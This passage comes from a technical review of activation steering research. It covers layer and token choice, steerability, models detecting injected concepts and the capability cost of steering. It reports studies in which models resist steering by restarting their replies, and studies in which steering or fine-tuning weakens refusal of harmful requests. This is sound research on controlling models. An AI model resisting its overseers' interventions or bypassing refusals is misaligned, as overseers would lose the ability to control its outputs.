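Next they edited the examples used to build the vectors, computed new vectors and ran LayerNavigator again. According to the abstract, the chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions, but the paper's detailed results include an average shift of 20 positions for vectors made with principal component analysis in Qwen3 30B. The chosen layer moved less for difference-of-means vectors, as the table shows. The table also gives the distance between LayerNavigator's choice and the best layer in a full sweep, before and after the edits. Figures for edited text are averages over the three programs.

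| Model | Behaviour | Shift in chosen layer | Distance from best, original text | Distance from best, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Following a religion | 6.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Conscientiousness | 2.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Self-improvement | 6.0 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | Following a religion | 0.7 | 1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | Conscientiousness | 3.0 | 1 | 15.0 |
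| Qwen3 14B | Self-improvement | 5.0 | 2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Following a religion | 6.3 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Conscientiousness | 2.0 | 23 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Self-improvement | 4.3 | 1 | 18.7 |

On the original text, the layer LayerNavigator chose was within two layers of the best one in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, it was 23 layers away, and steering there only changed the average probability of the target answer from 0.94 to 0.93.

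The edits made LayerNavigator less accurate, more by moving the best layer than by moving its choice. For conscientiousness in Qwen3 14B, the choice moved by only 3 layers on average, but its distance from the best layer grew from 1 to 15, so the best layer must have moved by at least 11. Testing every layer on the original text would also have missed that change, so automatic selection isn't the only method with this weakness. The programs had also searched for edits that made steering fail at the original layer, and that search may have made other layers look better.

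Le and Le didn't test the other three methods. The predictor in *Where to Steer* still worked with an added sentence, but deliberate edits are a harder test. For TopoSteer, Nguyen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the score can change when the points move. With 700 pairs, that limit is 1,398 times the largest movement of any point, which is far too loose to guarantee a stable ranking.

### What a user gains over a plain sweep

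The scoring methods save the most time when each test is slow. A sweep of 32 layers at five strengths with 50 questions needs 8,000 tests. This is quick if each test only reads off the scores for two answers, but slow if the model has to write a reply and a judge has to score it. Testing only LayerNavigator's choice and the two layers on each side of it would cut the number to 1,250, and on Le and Le's original text those five layers would have included the best one in eight of nine cases. The scoring methods save even more if the user wants to steer several layers at once, since there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32.

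A layer with a high score still needs these tests. The user can't tell from the scores which α to use or whether the text will stay fluent, and the best layer can change with both. The shortlist also needs testing on prompts worded like those the model will receive in real use, because the best layer for neatly worded test questions may not be the best for those prompts.

If the user has the resources to test every layer, the predictor in *Where to Steer* can still provide stronger steering from much the same tests. But each prompt has to pass through a second model before steering starts, which adds less than a second, and the user has to train a new predictor for each behaviour.

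## Does it matter which component and which tokens are steered?

Both choices matter, but the evidence is better for tokens than for components. Steering only the last token of the prompt can change a reply nearly as much as steering every token, with less harm to the model's other abilities. Comparisons of components give conflicting results, partly because they rarely steer them with equal strength.

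### Places to add a vector inside a layer

A vector added to the residual stream reaches every later attention block and MLP. Adding it to the output of an MLP sounds more targeted. But in models such as Llama and Mistral, that output goes straight into the stream. If m is the MLP's output, then

h + (m + αv) = (h + m) + αv

so pushing the MLP's output with a fixed vector is the same as pushing the stream just after the MLP. In practice the two differ because researchers build v from different activations and set the strength on a different scale. The same applies to the attention output, except that the vector also reaches the MLP of the same layer.

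Each attention head in Llama 2 7B outputs 128 numbers, which a fixed weight matrix maps to a vector that is added to the residual stream. Adding a constant vector to a head's output therefore adds a constant vector to the stream, but only in directions that head can write to. Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention (2023) steers only the heads whose outputs best allowed a classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones.

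As with layers, a head that separates the examples well can be a poor place to steer, though that recipe assumes it is a good one. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tried a version of the recipe on questions about social norms. In a Llama model, the best head separated the two classes with 78.5% accuracy on validation data, but steering the selected heads didn't make the target answer more likely.

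Changing attention keys changes how much attention each token receives, which can itself damage the output. Adding the same vector to every key has no effect on the attention weights, so key steering has to treat some tokens differently from others.

### Comparisons between components

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) strengthened refusal at several sites and measured each push relative to the typical length of the activations at that site. Before steering, every harmful request in the test succeeded on Mistral 7B. A push of 0.5 at the MLP output cut the success rate to 0% and left the text coherent. At the attention output, the most effective push that left the text coherent was 1, and it cut the success rate only to 85%.

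The residual stream is harder to judge because the paper's main tests there started at a push of 0.25. In an extra test with 40 prompts per setting, smaller pushes could also cut the success rate by at least 20 percentage points while the text stayed coherent. The stream needs smaller values because a push is measured relative to the length of the activation it changes. The MLP output in Mistral had a length of only 1.33, so a push of 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.67. The stream is usually much longer, so a push of 0.5 there adds a much longer vector. A fair comparison would add vectors of equal length.

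Steering attention worked better than steering the MLPs in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026), which steered a small Gemma model to write more varied tests for computer code. More of the tests ran correctly with moderate MLP steering, but attention steering still worked at higher strengths and its tests covered more of the code. The goal was variety rather than a particular trait, so the result may not apply to traits such as refusal.

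*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds for steering the stream after the whole layer. In its method, small trained modules compute the push from the current activation. A module that receives only the MLP's output misses what attention and earlier layers contributed, and in a small Llama 3.2 model the MLP's output vector was only 40% to 70% as long as the layer's full output. But the argument doesn't apply to a fixed vector, which has the same effect whether it is added to the MLP's output or to the stream after the layer.

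Their experiments with trained fixed vectors also gave mixed results. They compared vectors added to the stream at every layer with LoFiT, an earlier method that trains vectors for selected attention heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, the stream vectors scored on average 1.7 points below full fine-tuning, and LoFiT scored 9.2 points below. Most of that gap came from one two-choice test on which LoFiT scored 48.7%, about the same as guessing. On Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 4B, LoFiT scored slightly higher than the stream vectors.

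### One layer or several?

Adding the same vector v with strength α at each of k layers adds a total of kαv to the residual stream, plus any changes the layers in between make in response. Steering five layers at α = 2 therefore adds 10v directly. To add the same total as a single layer at α = 2, each of the five layers would need α = 0.4.

Dividing the steering strength by the number of layers is only a starting point, because vectors built at different layers point in somewhat different directions. Five vectors of length 2 add up to a length of 10 if they all point the same way, but only about 4.5 if they are at right angles to one another. Steering at one layer also changes the activations that later layers receive, and vectors built from an unsteered model don't account for that change.

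Steering more layers doesn't reliably help. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) tested Linear-AcT, a method that rescales and shifts each number in an activation to resemble examples of the concept. Steering all layers instead of one raised its score from 0.144 to 0.187 in Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 9B it lowered the score to 0.161.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, make a model follow instructions more closely by multiplying the keys of the instruction's tokens by a fixed factor, rather than adding a vector. They measure the strength of this method, DIRECTER, by the number of layers in which they scale the keys. The change in the model's activations grew smoothly as they scaled the keys in more layers, but levelled off almost at once when they raised the factor.

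Softmax explains why the effect levels off suddenly. Suppose an instruction token has an attention score of 2 and twenty other tokens have scores of 0. The instruction token gets 27% of the attention. Multiplying its key by 5 raises its score to 10 and its share to 99.9%, so multiplying by 100 instead would barely increase the share. This explanation applies to multiplying keys, and doesn't show that the number of layers is a better control than α when adding a vector to the residual stream.

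DIRECTER fixes the factor at 100 and adjusts the number of layers for every token. It first ranks the layers by scaling the keys in one layer at a time and measuring how far attention inputs and outputs change direction across the network. Then, for each new token:

1. Run the model without steering, then with every layer steered.
2. Accept the steered prediction if its top token had at least half the probability of the unsteered model's top token in the unsteered run.
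3. Otherwise, drop the less influential half of the layers and try again.
4. If no set of layers passes, use the unsteered prediction.

On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as "do not use any commas", DIRECTER raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 77.5% to 81.8%. Steering one or two fixed layers helped slightly, while steering many layers all the time sharply reduced accuracy. DIRECTER still reached 80.2% with the layers in random order, so more of the gain came from the acceptance test than from the layer ranking. The method lowered overall speed by about 16% and increased the time to the first token from 0.03 to 1.16 seconds.

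### Prompt tokens or generated tokens?

Most methods steer either one position or every chosen position equally, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out. The choice of positions greatly affects how much strength a model can take. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, looked for the smallest multiplier of a difference-of-means vector at which most replies began to break down:

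| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering the whole prompt probably does so much damage because the model then has no undisturbed copy of the question to attend to. Surprisingly, steering every generated token was no more harmful than steering one prompt token. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, which gave errors little time to build up, so longer replies might break at lower strengths. A position that tolerates stronger steering also isn't necessarily better, since a single token may need a stronger push to have the same effect.

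### Steering only the first few tokens

Prefix steering starts at the last prompt token and stops after a set number of tokens. With a prefix of one, it steers only the last prompt token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested prefix steering on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The target behaviours were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem.

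Steering only a prefix of one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and the models stayed more accurate on general-knowledge or maths questions. In OLMo 3 7B, steering longer prefixes made refusal only slightly more common and reduced accuracy further. Steering throughout gave stronger control in some cases.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to steering throughout. Zhu and Zhu tried relative strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. From the settings that kept at least 80% of the unsteered score on general ability, they chose the one with the most target behaviour. If steering throughout worked best at 0.3, for example, they would have missed it.

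They also tested whether fading the push out works as well as stopping it. Where t counts tokens from the last prompt token and c₀ is the starting strength, the two schedules were

linear: c(t) = c₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0)

exponential: c(t) = c₀ · e^(−t/128)

The linear schedule reaches zero at token K. On OLMo 3 7B, neither schedule consistently beat a short prefix on both control and accuracy, and neither did two methods that compute the strength as the model runs. A one-token prefix generally preserved the most accuracy, while five tokens gave more control. The exponential schedule might do better if it faded faster, because over a 512-token reply it adds as much steering in total as about 126 tokens at full strength.

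A stronger push can partly make up for a shorter prefix. If attention weights stay fixed, one steered token can have the same effect on an attention head's output as many tokens steered at strength λ, provided its own strength is

β = λ · (attention on all the steered tokens) / (attention on the chosen token)

Suppose λ is 0.1 and there are 128 steered tokens. Then β is 0.4 if the chosen token gets a quarter of their combined attention, and 12.8 if all 128 get equal attention. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted value brought the attention outputs closer together than any other strength tested. This value may not be the best one to use, because matching the effect of full steering could also reproduce its damage.

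It is unclear why such brief steering has a lasting effect. One possible explanation is that the steered token's keys and values stay in the cache, where later tokens can attend to them. Another is that steering changes the first words of the reply, and a model that has written "Sorry" tends to go on refusing. The formatting results slightly favour the cache explanation, because the format appears only in the last line, after long reasoning that may contain few signs of it. Zhu and Zhu didn't test the two explanations separately.

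### Steering a random share of tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, decide at random whether to steer each token:

h ← h + gαv

where g is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. They reduced toxic language and induced fear or sadness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using vectors built from sparse autoencoder features. For each task, they chose α with every token steered and kept it fixed as p fell. In Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. The emotions needed about 70% of the tokens to keep over 75% of the effect.

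They also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, with one random draw deciding whether to steer a text at all. These are some of the results for Gemma, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Tokens steered | p | Actual share steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
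| First 32 | 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 | 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

The paper concludes that random steering did better on toxicity over much of the range. But when p is low, the first-token method leaves most texts unsteered, which lowers its average. At p = 0.9, it did about as well as random steering of a similar share of tokens, or slightly better.

Steering only the first 32 tokens achieved most of full steering's reduction in toxicity but only about a quarter of its rise in fear. Brief steering may be enough to avoid a toxic opening, while fear seems to need either continued steering or stronger steering at the start. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities, because α stayed at the value chosen for full steering.

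Sparse steering needs a larger α. In a separate test on fear, Eshraghi and colleagues looked for the strength that raised fear most without spoiling fluency. In both models, this strength tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell. Steering more tokens and steering each one more strongly are partly interchangeable, so a user who switches from full to sparse steering should choose the strength again.

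In Gemma, perplexity and repetition both rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, reports both measures for replies to ordinary instructions under steering against toxicity. It compares steering randomly chosen tokens with two other rules. One steers the tokens whose activations point least towards the target behaviour. The other also considers recent tokens, and steers more often when the text has been off target for a while. Each table cell gives perplexity, then the fraction of three-word sequences that recur.

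| Share steered | Random | Least aligned | Least aligned, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6; 0.02 | 23.1; 0.01 | 22.8; 0.01 |
| 50% | 30.2; 0.04 | 24.5; 0.02 | 23.9; 0.01 |
| 80% | 39.9; 0.09 | 27.8; 0.03 | 26.5; 0.02 |

The values were 23.0 and 0.01 without steering, and 41.2 and 0.09 with every token steered. Steering a random 80% of tokens was almost as damaging as steering all of them, while the other two rules did far less harm at the same share. When only the smallest shares of tokens were steered, those two rules also changed the target behaviour two to three times as much as random choice did. Steering the tokens where the model was least certain of the next word worked poorly at those shares.

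Both papers used safeguards that make these figures better than plain steering would produce. They restored each steered activation to its original length, limited how far it could point along the vector, and penalised repeated words. In one of the first paper's tests on Gemma, turning the safeguards off raised perplexity from about 30 to 82.

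## Why do some behaviours, inputs and models resist steering?

A steering vector can work well on average and still have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on many individual inputs. This can happen when the examples used to compute the vector don't differ in a consistent direction, or when the prompt makes the target behaviour so unlikely that moderate steering can't produce it. Llama 3.3 70B has also returned to the user's question while researchers were still steering it away, though only in about 4% of replies.

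### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of two-choice questions, steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and calculated the steerability of each question. For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between questions. It was negative for some, which means that steering towards the behaviour made the model less likely to choose the answer that shows it. They call these questions anti-steerable, and in several datasets they made up almost half the total.

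Part of the problem came from the answer format. The target answer was A as often as B in the examples, so the vector shouldn't have favoured either letter. But the models were still easier to steer when the target answer was one letter rather than the other, and which letter varied by dataset. Suppose a vector raises the score of the target answer, relative to the other answer, by 3 when the target is A but lowers it by 1 when the target is B. The average effect is +1, yet half the questions move the wrong way. "Yes" and "No" answers showed a similar bias. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. The experiment also used one fixed layer per model, and the best layer varies between inputs, so some of these questions might have responded to steering at a different layer.

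Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. When they added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts, the vectors usually still worked, but less well. The vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is inconvenient because people often steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

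Two models are too few to show how much results depend on the model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. They used two methods related to ordinary steering vectors. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts that contain worked examples of the task. Researchers add it to the residual stream when the model processes a prompt without examples. A task vector is an activation from a similar prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation on the new prompt instead of being added to it. The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations in which each method recovered a given share of the accuracy the model reaches with five worked examples.

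| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Searching over strengths, layers and numbers of heads fixed many of the failures, so some apparent resistance was due to poorly chosen settings. But in about a quarter of the combinations, no setting recovered even half the accuracy. The best layer and strength differed between models, and Da Silva and colleagues found no feature of model design that explained the differences. Instruction tuning also had no consistent effect, helping function vectors but hurting task vectors. These tasks have one-word answers, so the failure rates may not apply to traits such as sycophancy.

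### Can the training activations predict success?

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the examples. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, at layer 13 and α = 1. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% of questions in individual datasets. These figures include tiny shifts, so they overstate how often steering would change the answer a user sees.

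Two properties of the training activations predicted that a dataset would steer well: the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and the two sets of activations separated cleanly along the steering vector. LayerNavigator uses two similar properties to score layers.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has a single direction. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt, such as prompts with added instructions or worked examples. The vectors steered about equally well, although the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07 (nearly perpendicular).

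Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and to 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (W₊ + W₋)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and W₊ and W₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. If the average activations of the two sets are 4 apart and each set has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 16/16 = 1. Doubling both variances halves the ratio.

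Across all models, datasets and layers, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either dataset or layer. The layer result shows that the correlation wasn't only due to some layers being better for steering than others. Agreement between pairs correlated with steerability nearly as strongly.

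To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction, mixed with other features as noise. The ratio closely tracked how well difference of means recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was only weakly related to how many other features were active. So a low ratio may mean that the vector points the wrong way, in which case better examples could help. But the artificial data had one true direction by design, and the behaviours that steer worst may not have one. The tests on real models used only two-choice questions, so they don't show whether a high ratio predicts good written replies.

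### Which kinds of behaviour respond?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied written replies and found no link between separation and success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours of five types: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as a pirate, features of style such as double spacing, and public figures such as Marie Curie. Across these behaviours, the correlation between separation and the average trait score was −0.05.

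This conflicts less with the other two studies than it seems. Bas and Novak measured the raw difference between the two sets of examples, without dividing by the spread within each set. They also describe the measure inconsistently, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between judged trait scores. Still, nobody has shown that the signal-to-noise ratio works for free text, which is what most users care about.

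GPT-4.1 scored replies steered at coefficients from 1 to 20, rating the trait, coherence and relevance from 0 to 100. Trait scores usually rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering. The fall at high strength differs from the S-curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict for a concept's words. A judge scoring how convincingly a reply plays a pirate will mark down garbled text, even if it is full of pirate vocabulary.

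The paper is inconsistent about which types of behaviour respond best. In its account of the strength curves, stock characters and style features peak highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peak lower. But in its summary of average scores, personality traits score 90.8, misaligned behaviours 71.3 and stock characters 67.1. These averages don't subtract the unsteered model's scores, so a trait that Llama already shows, such as agreeableness, may have an advantage. Public figures come last in both accounts, with an average of 51.4 in the summary. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the facts and manner of speech needed to imitate Marie Curie convincingly.

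The amount of data also mattered. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked at higher coefficients, although the raw difference between the two sets shrank with more examples.

### When a direction represents a concept but has no effect

The same vector can also succeed in one context and fail in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, distinguish between a direction that represents a concept, in the sense that it can detect the concept in activations, and a context in which a push along that direction changes the output. If F is again the combined probability of the concept's tokens, they show that for a small push

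change in F ≈ α × capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the scores of the possible next tokens, whether or not they belong to the concept. Responsiveness equals √(F(1 − F)), so it is small when F is near 0 or 1, as is the slope of the S-curve. Alignment is the correlation between the change in a token's score and whether the token belongs to the concept. When alignment is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

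In the earlier three-token example, A and B started with a combined probability of 0.30. Capacity was 1.01, responsiveness 0.46 and alignment 0.98, so F initially grew by about 0.455 per unit of α. If another prompt gave A and B probabilities of only 0.0005 and 0.0025, the same vector with the same effect on each token's score would initially increase F by only 0.0065 per unit of α, about a seventieth as much. In a real model, the effect on each score also changes between prompts, because it depends on how the later layers process the added vector in that context.

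Shafran and Geva measured the three factors for 50 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, which is one possible explanation for anti-steerable questions.

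Alignment varied because the best direction for a concept differed between contexts. Directions calculated separately for each context had a cosine similarity below 0.2 for the same concept in most of the models. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the alignment of the context's own best direction. A single fixed vector is therefore a compromise between contexts, as is a single fixed strength.

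They also tested what steering can do while the text stays fluent. At strengths that kept the fluency score at or above 0.8 out of 1, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the 2.5% most likely. Random directions gave the same pattern, so the limit seems to come from the context rather than the vector. In Llama and Mistral, higher strengths moved much more probability to unlikely tokens, but the text was becoming incoherent by then.

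This limit still allows many different continuations, because the top 2.5% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is some 3,200 tokens. It is also consistent with the poor results for public figures, since the words that make an impression of Marie Curie convincing may be very unlikely in a reply to an ordinary question. However, the experiments measured lists of words, so they have the same weakness as the simplified model on traits such as sycophancy.

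How well a direction detected a concept was also a poor predictor of its capacity. When Shafran and Geva restricted trained classifiers to high-capacity directions, detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. People who use difference-of-means vectors have less to gain, because those vectors already had more capacity than the unrestricted classifiers, and the restricted classifiers often only matched them.

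### Returning to the task while still being steered

Low responsiveness is a passive kind of resistance. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe a more active kind, in which a model drifts off topic, says it has made a mistake and starts again. They asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering every generated token towards an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

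Such recoveries are rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and scored higher on the new attempt in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models improved after a restart in fewer than 1% of replies. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. The restart counts exclude replies that drift back to the topic without announcing it. The improvement figures include any higher score, even if the second attempt is still poor.

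How often the model recovered depended on the steering strength. For the main test, McKenzie and colleagues set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. In a separate test, they used the same ten strengths for every feature. Recoveries peaked at 1.0% of replies, at a strength slightly below the average used in the main test. Weaker steering caused too little drift to correct, while stronger steering produced repetitive text. The peak was lower than the main test's 3.8% because a shared strength is too weak for some features and too strong for others.

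There is much less evidence on layers. The researchers steered the 70B model at layer 33, a fractional depth of about 0.41, because the results there were better and the recoveries easier to interpret. For Gemma 2 27B, they tried two layers and kept the one with more recoveries. They acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing the results could bias the study, and suggest that earlier steering leaves more layers in which the model can correct the change. They steered the 8B model at a depth of 0.59, so part of the gap between the two Llama models could come from the layer rather than from size or training.

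Reading off-topic text is apparently enough to make a model restart its reply, even if it does not detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the off-topic openings of steered replies. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in a matched test. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Continued steering therefore makes the model less likely to restart and its corrections less likely to succeed.

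Why the text improves after the restart is less clear. In 447 episodes, steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening from the unsteered model, and 54.5 when the model wrote it after correcting itself. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. Some of the rest may be a selection effect, because the study only counts an episode if the score improved. But internal processes probably contribute too, because setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing similar random features did not.

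Prompting the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%. All these tests steered towards irrelevant topics, so they don't show whether a model would recover in the same way from steering towards honesty or refusal, where the steered text may still answer the question.

### Detecting an injected concept

A model might also detect steering before it has written anything off topic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) tested this in several Claude models. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector for a word such as "dust", and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and correctly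 named the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network, with a strength of 2, and did about as well with a strength of 4. At lower strengths the model usually denied that anything was there. At higher strengths it described the concept as if it were real or wrote garbled text. When the injection was at later layers, it sometimes reported the concept only after the word had appeared in its answer. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and the vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

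Later studies found the effect in open models but differed on which layer worked best. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) got the best results from Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62, close to Lindsey's position. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts in two much larger models. One of them, the 94-layer Qwen3 235B, reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies at layer 30 but only 3.6% at layer 80. Correct naming peaked much later, at layer 70, where it reached 13.9%. Lindsey's measure combines detection with naming, which may explain part of the difference.

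Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injected word was. Their controls also suggest that some of the apparent detection is a general tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At layer 30 and a strength of 6, 29% of its replies claimed that it felt it had hands. It still reported its own injection more often than it made these false claims at that setting, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of the detection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even accurate detection could be a simple sensitivity to irregular activations, with no representation of the model's own state.

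Training and prompting strongly affect whether a model reports what it detects. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the version of Gemma 3 27B without chat training claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, detected injections reliably after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper traces detection to features just after the injection layer that respond to the disturbance. These features suppress later ones that make the model answer "no" by default. Removing the direction for refusal from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar hidden signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false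 alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

Better detection doesn't seem to protect a model from steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts, and the best detected 95.5% of concepts absent from its training. In Gemma 2 9B, detection jumped from almost nothing below α = 1 to over 90% at α = 2. Yet when they steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than in the original models. The training may have weakened the models in other ways, since it also made one of them comply with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. Some of the original models' apparent resistance was also due to incoherent output. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, so they couldn't contain the intended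 wrong answer.

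## How much general capability does steering cost?

Published estimates of how much steering reduces a model's general abilities range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points of accuracy. Much of this spread seems to come from how strongly researchers steer, how many tokens they steer, and whether the model must pick an answer or write one. Raj's study is a good place to start for difference-of-means vectors, because Raj sets a limit on the loss and then looks for the most effective steering within that limit.

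### Steering within a loss budget

Raj worked with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, seven behaviours and both directions of steering, which makes 56 cases. Each case goes through four steps:

1. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, without looking at general ability.
2. At that layer, try four strengths in the chosen direction and measure accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks.
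3. Of the strengths that keep the loss within the budget on all three benchmarks, take the one that changes the behaviour most. If there is none, leave the model unsteered.
4. Fix the layer and the strength, then test the behaviour and the benchmarks again on new questions.

The benchmarks are MMLU (exam questions), ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description). Raj used 1,418 to 1,500 questions from each benchmark to choose the strength and another 1,172 to 1,500 for the final test. The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.

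The budget applies to a pessimistic estimate of the loss. Raj resamples the benchmark questions 10,000 times, calculates the change in accuracy each time, and takes the lower end of the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The rule is

lower end of (steered accuracy − unsteered accuracy) ≥ −budget

If accuracy fell by 1 point, with a range from a 2.2-point fall to a 0.2-point gain, the setting would meet the 3-point limit on accuracy loss but not the 1-point limit, because the range includes falls of more than 1 point. In the final test, every benchmark must meet the limit again, and the whole range for the behavioural gain must be above zero.

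The behavioural gains held up well on new questions. Across the 109 different settings that Raj chose under the three budgets, the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the new ones. The two sets of gains had a rank correlation of 0.945. General ability was less dependable, especially under the smallest budget.

| Loss budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Cases that passed both final tests | Share of nonzero cases |
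|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At 1 point, steering still changed the behaviour in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmark test. At 3 points, 48 of the 55 cases passed the behavioural test and 44 passed the benchmark test. Some of the behavioural failures may be due to small test sets. Corrigibility, for example, had only 68 questions.

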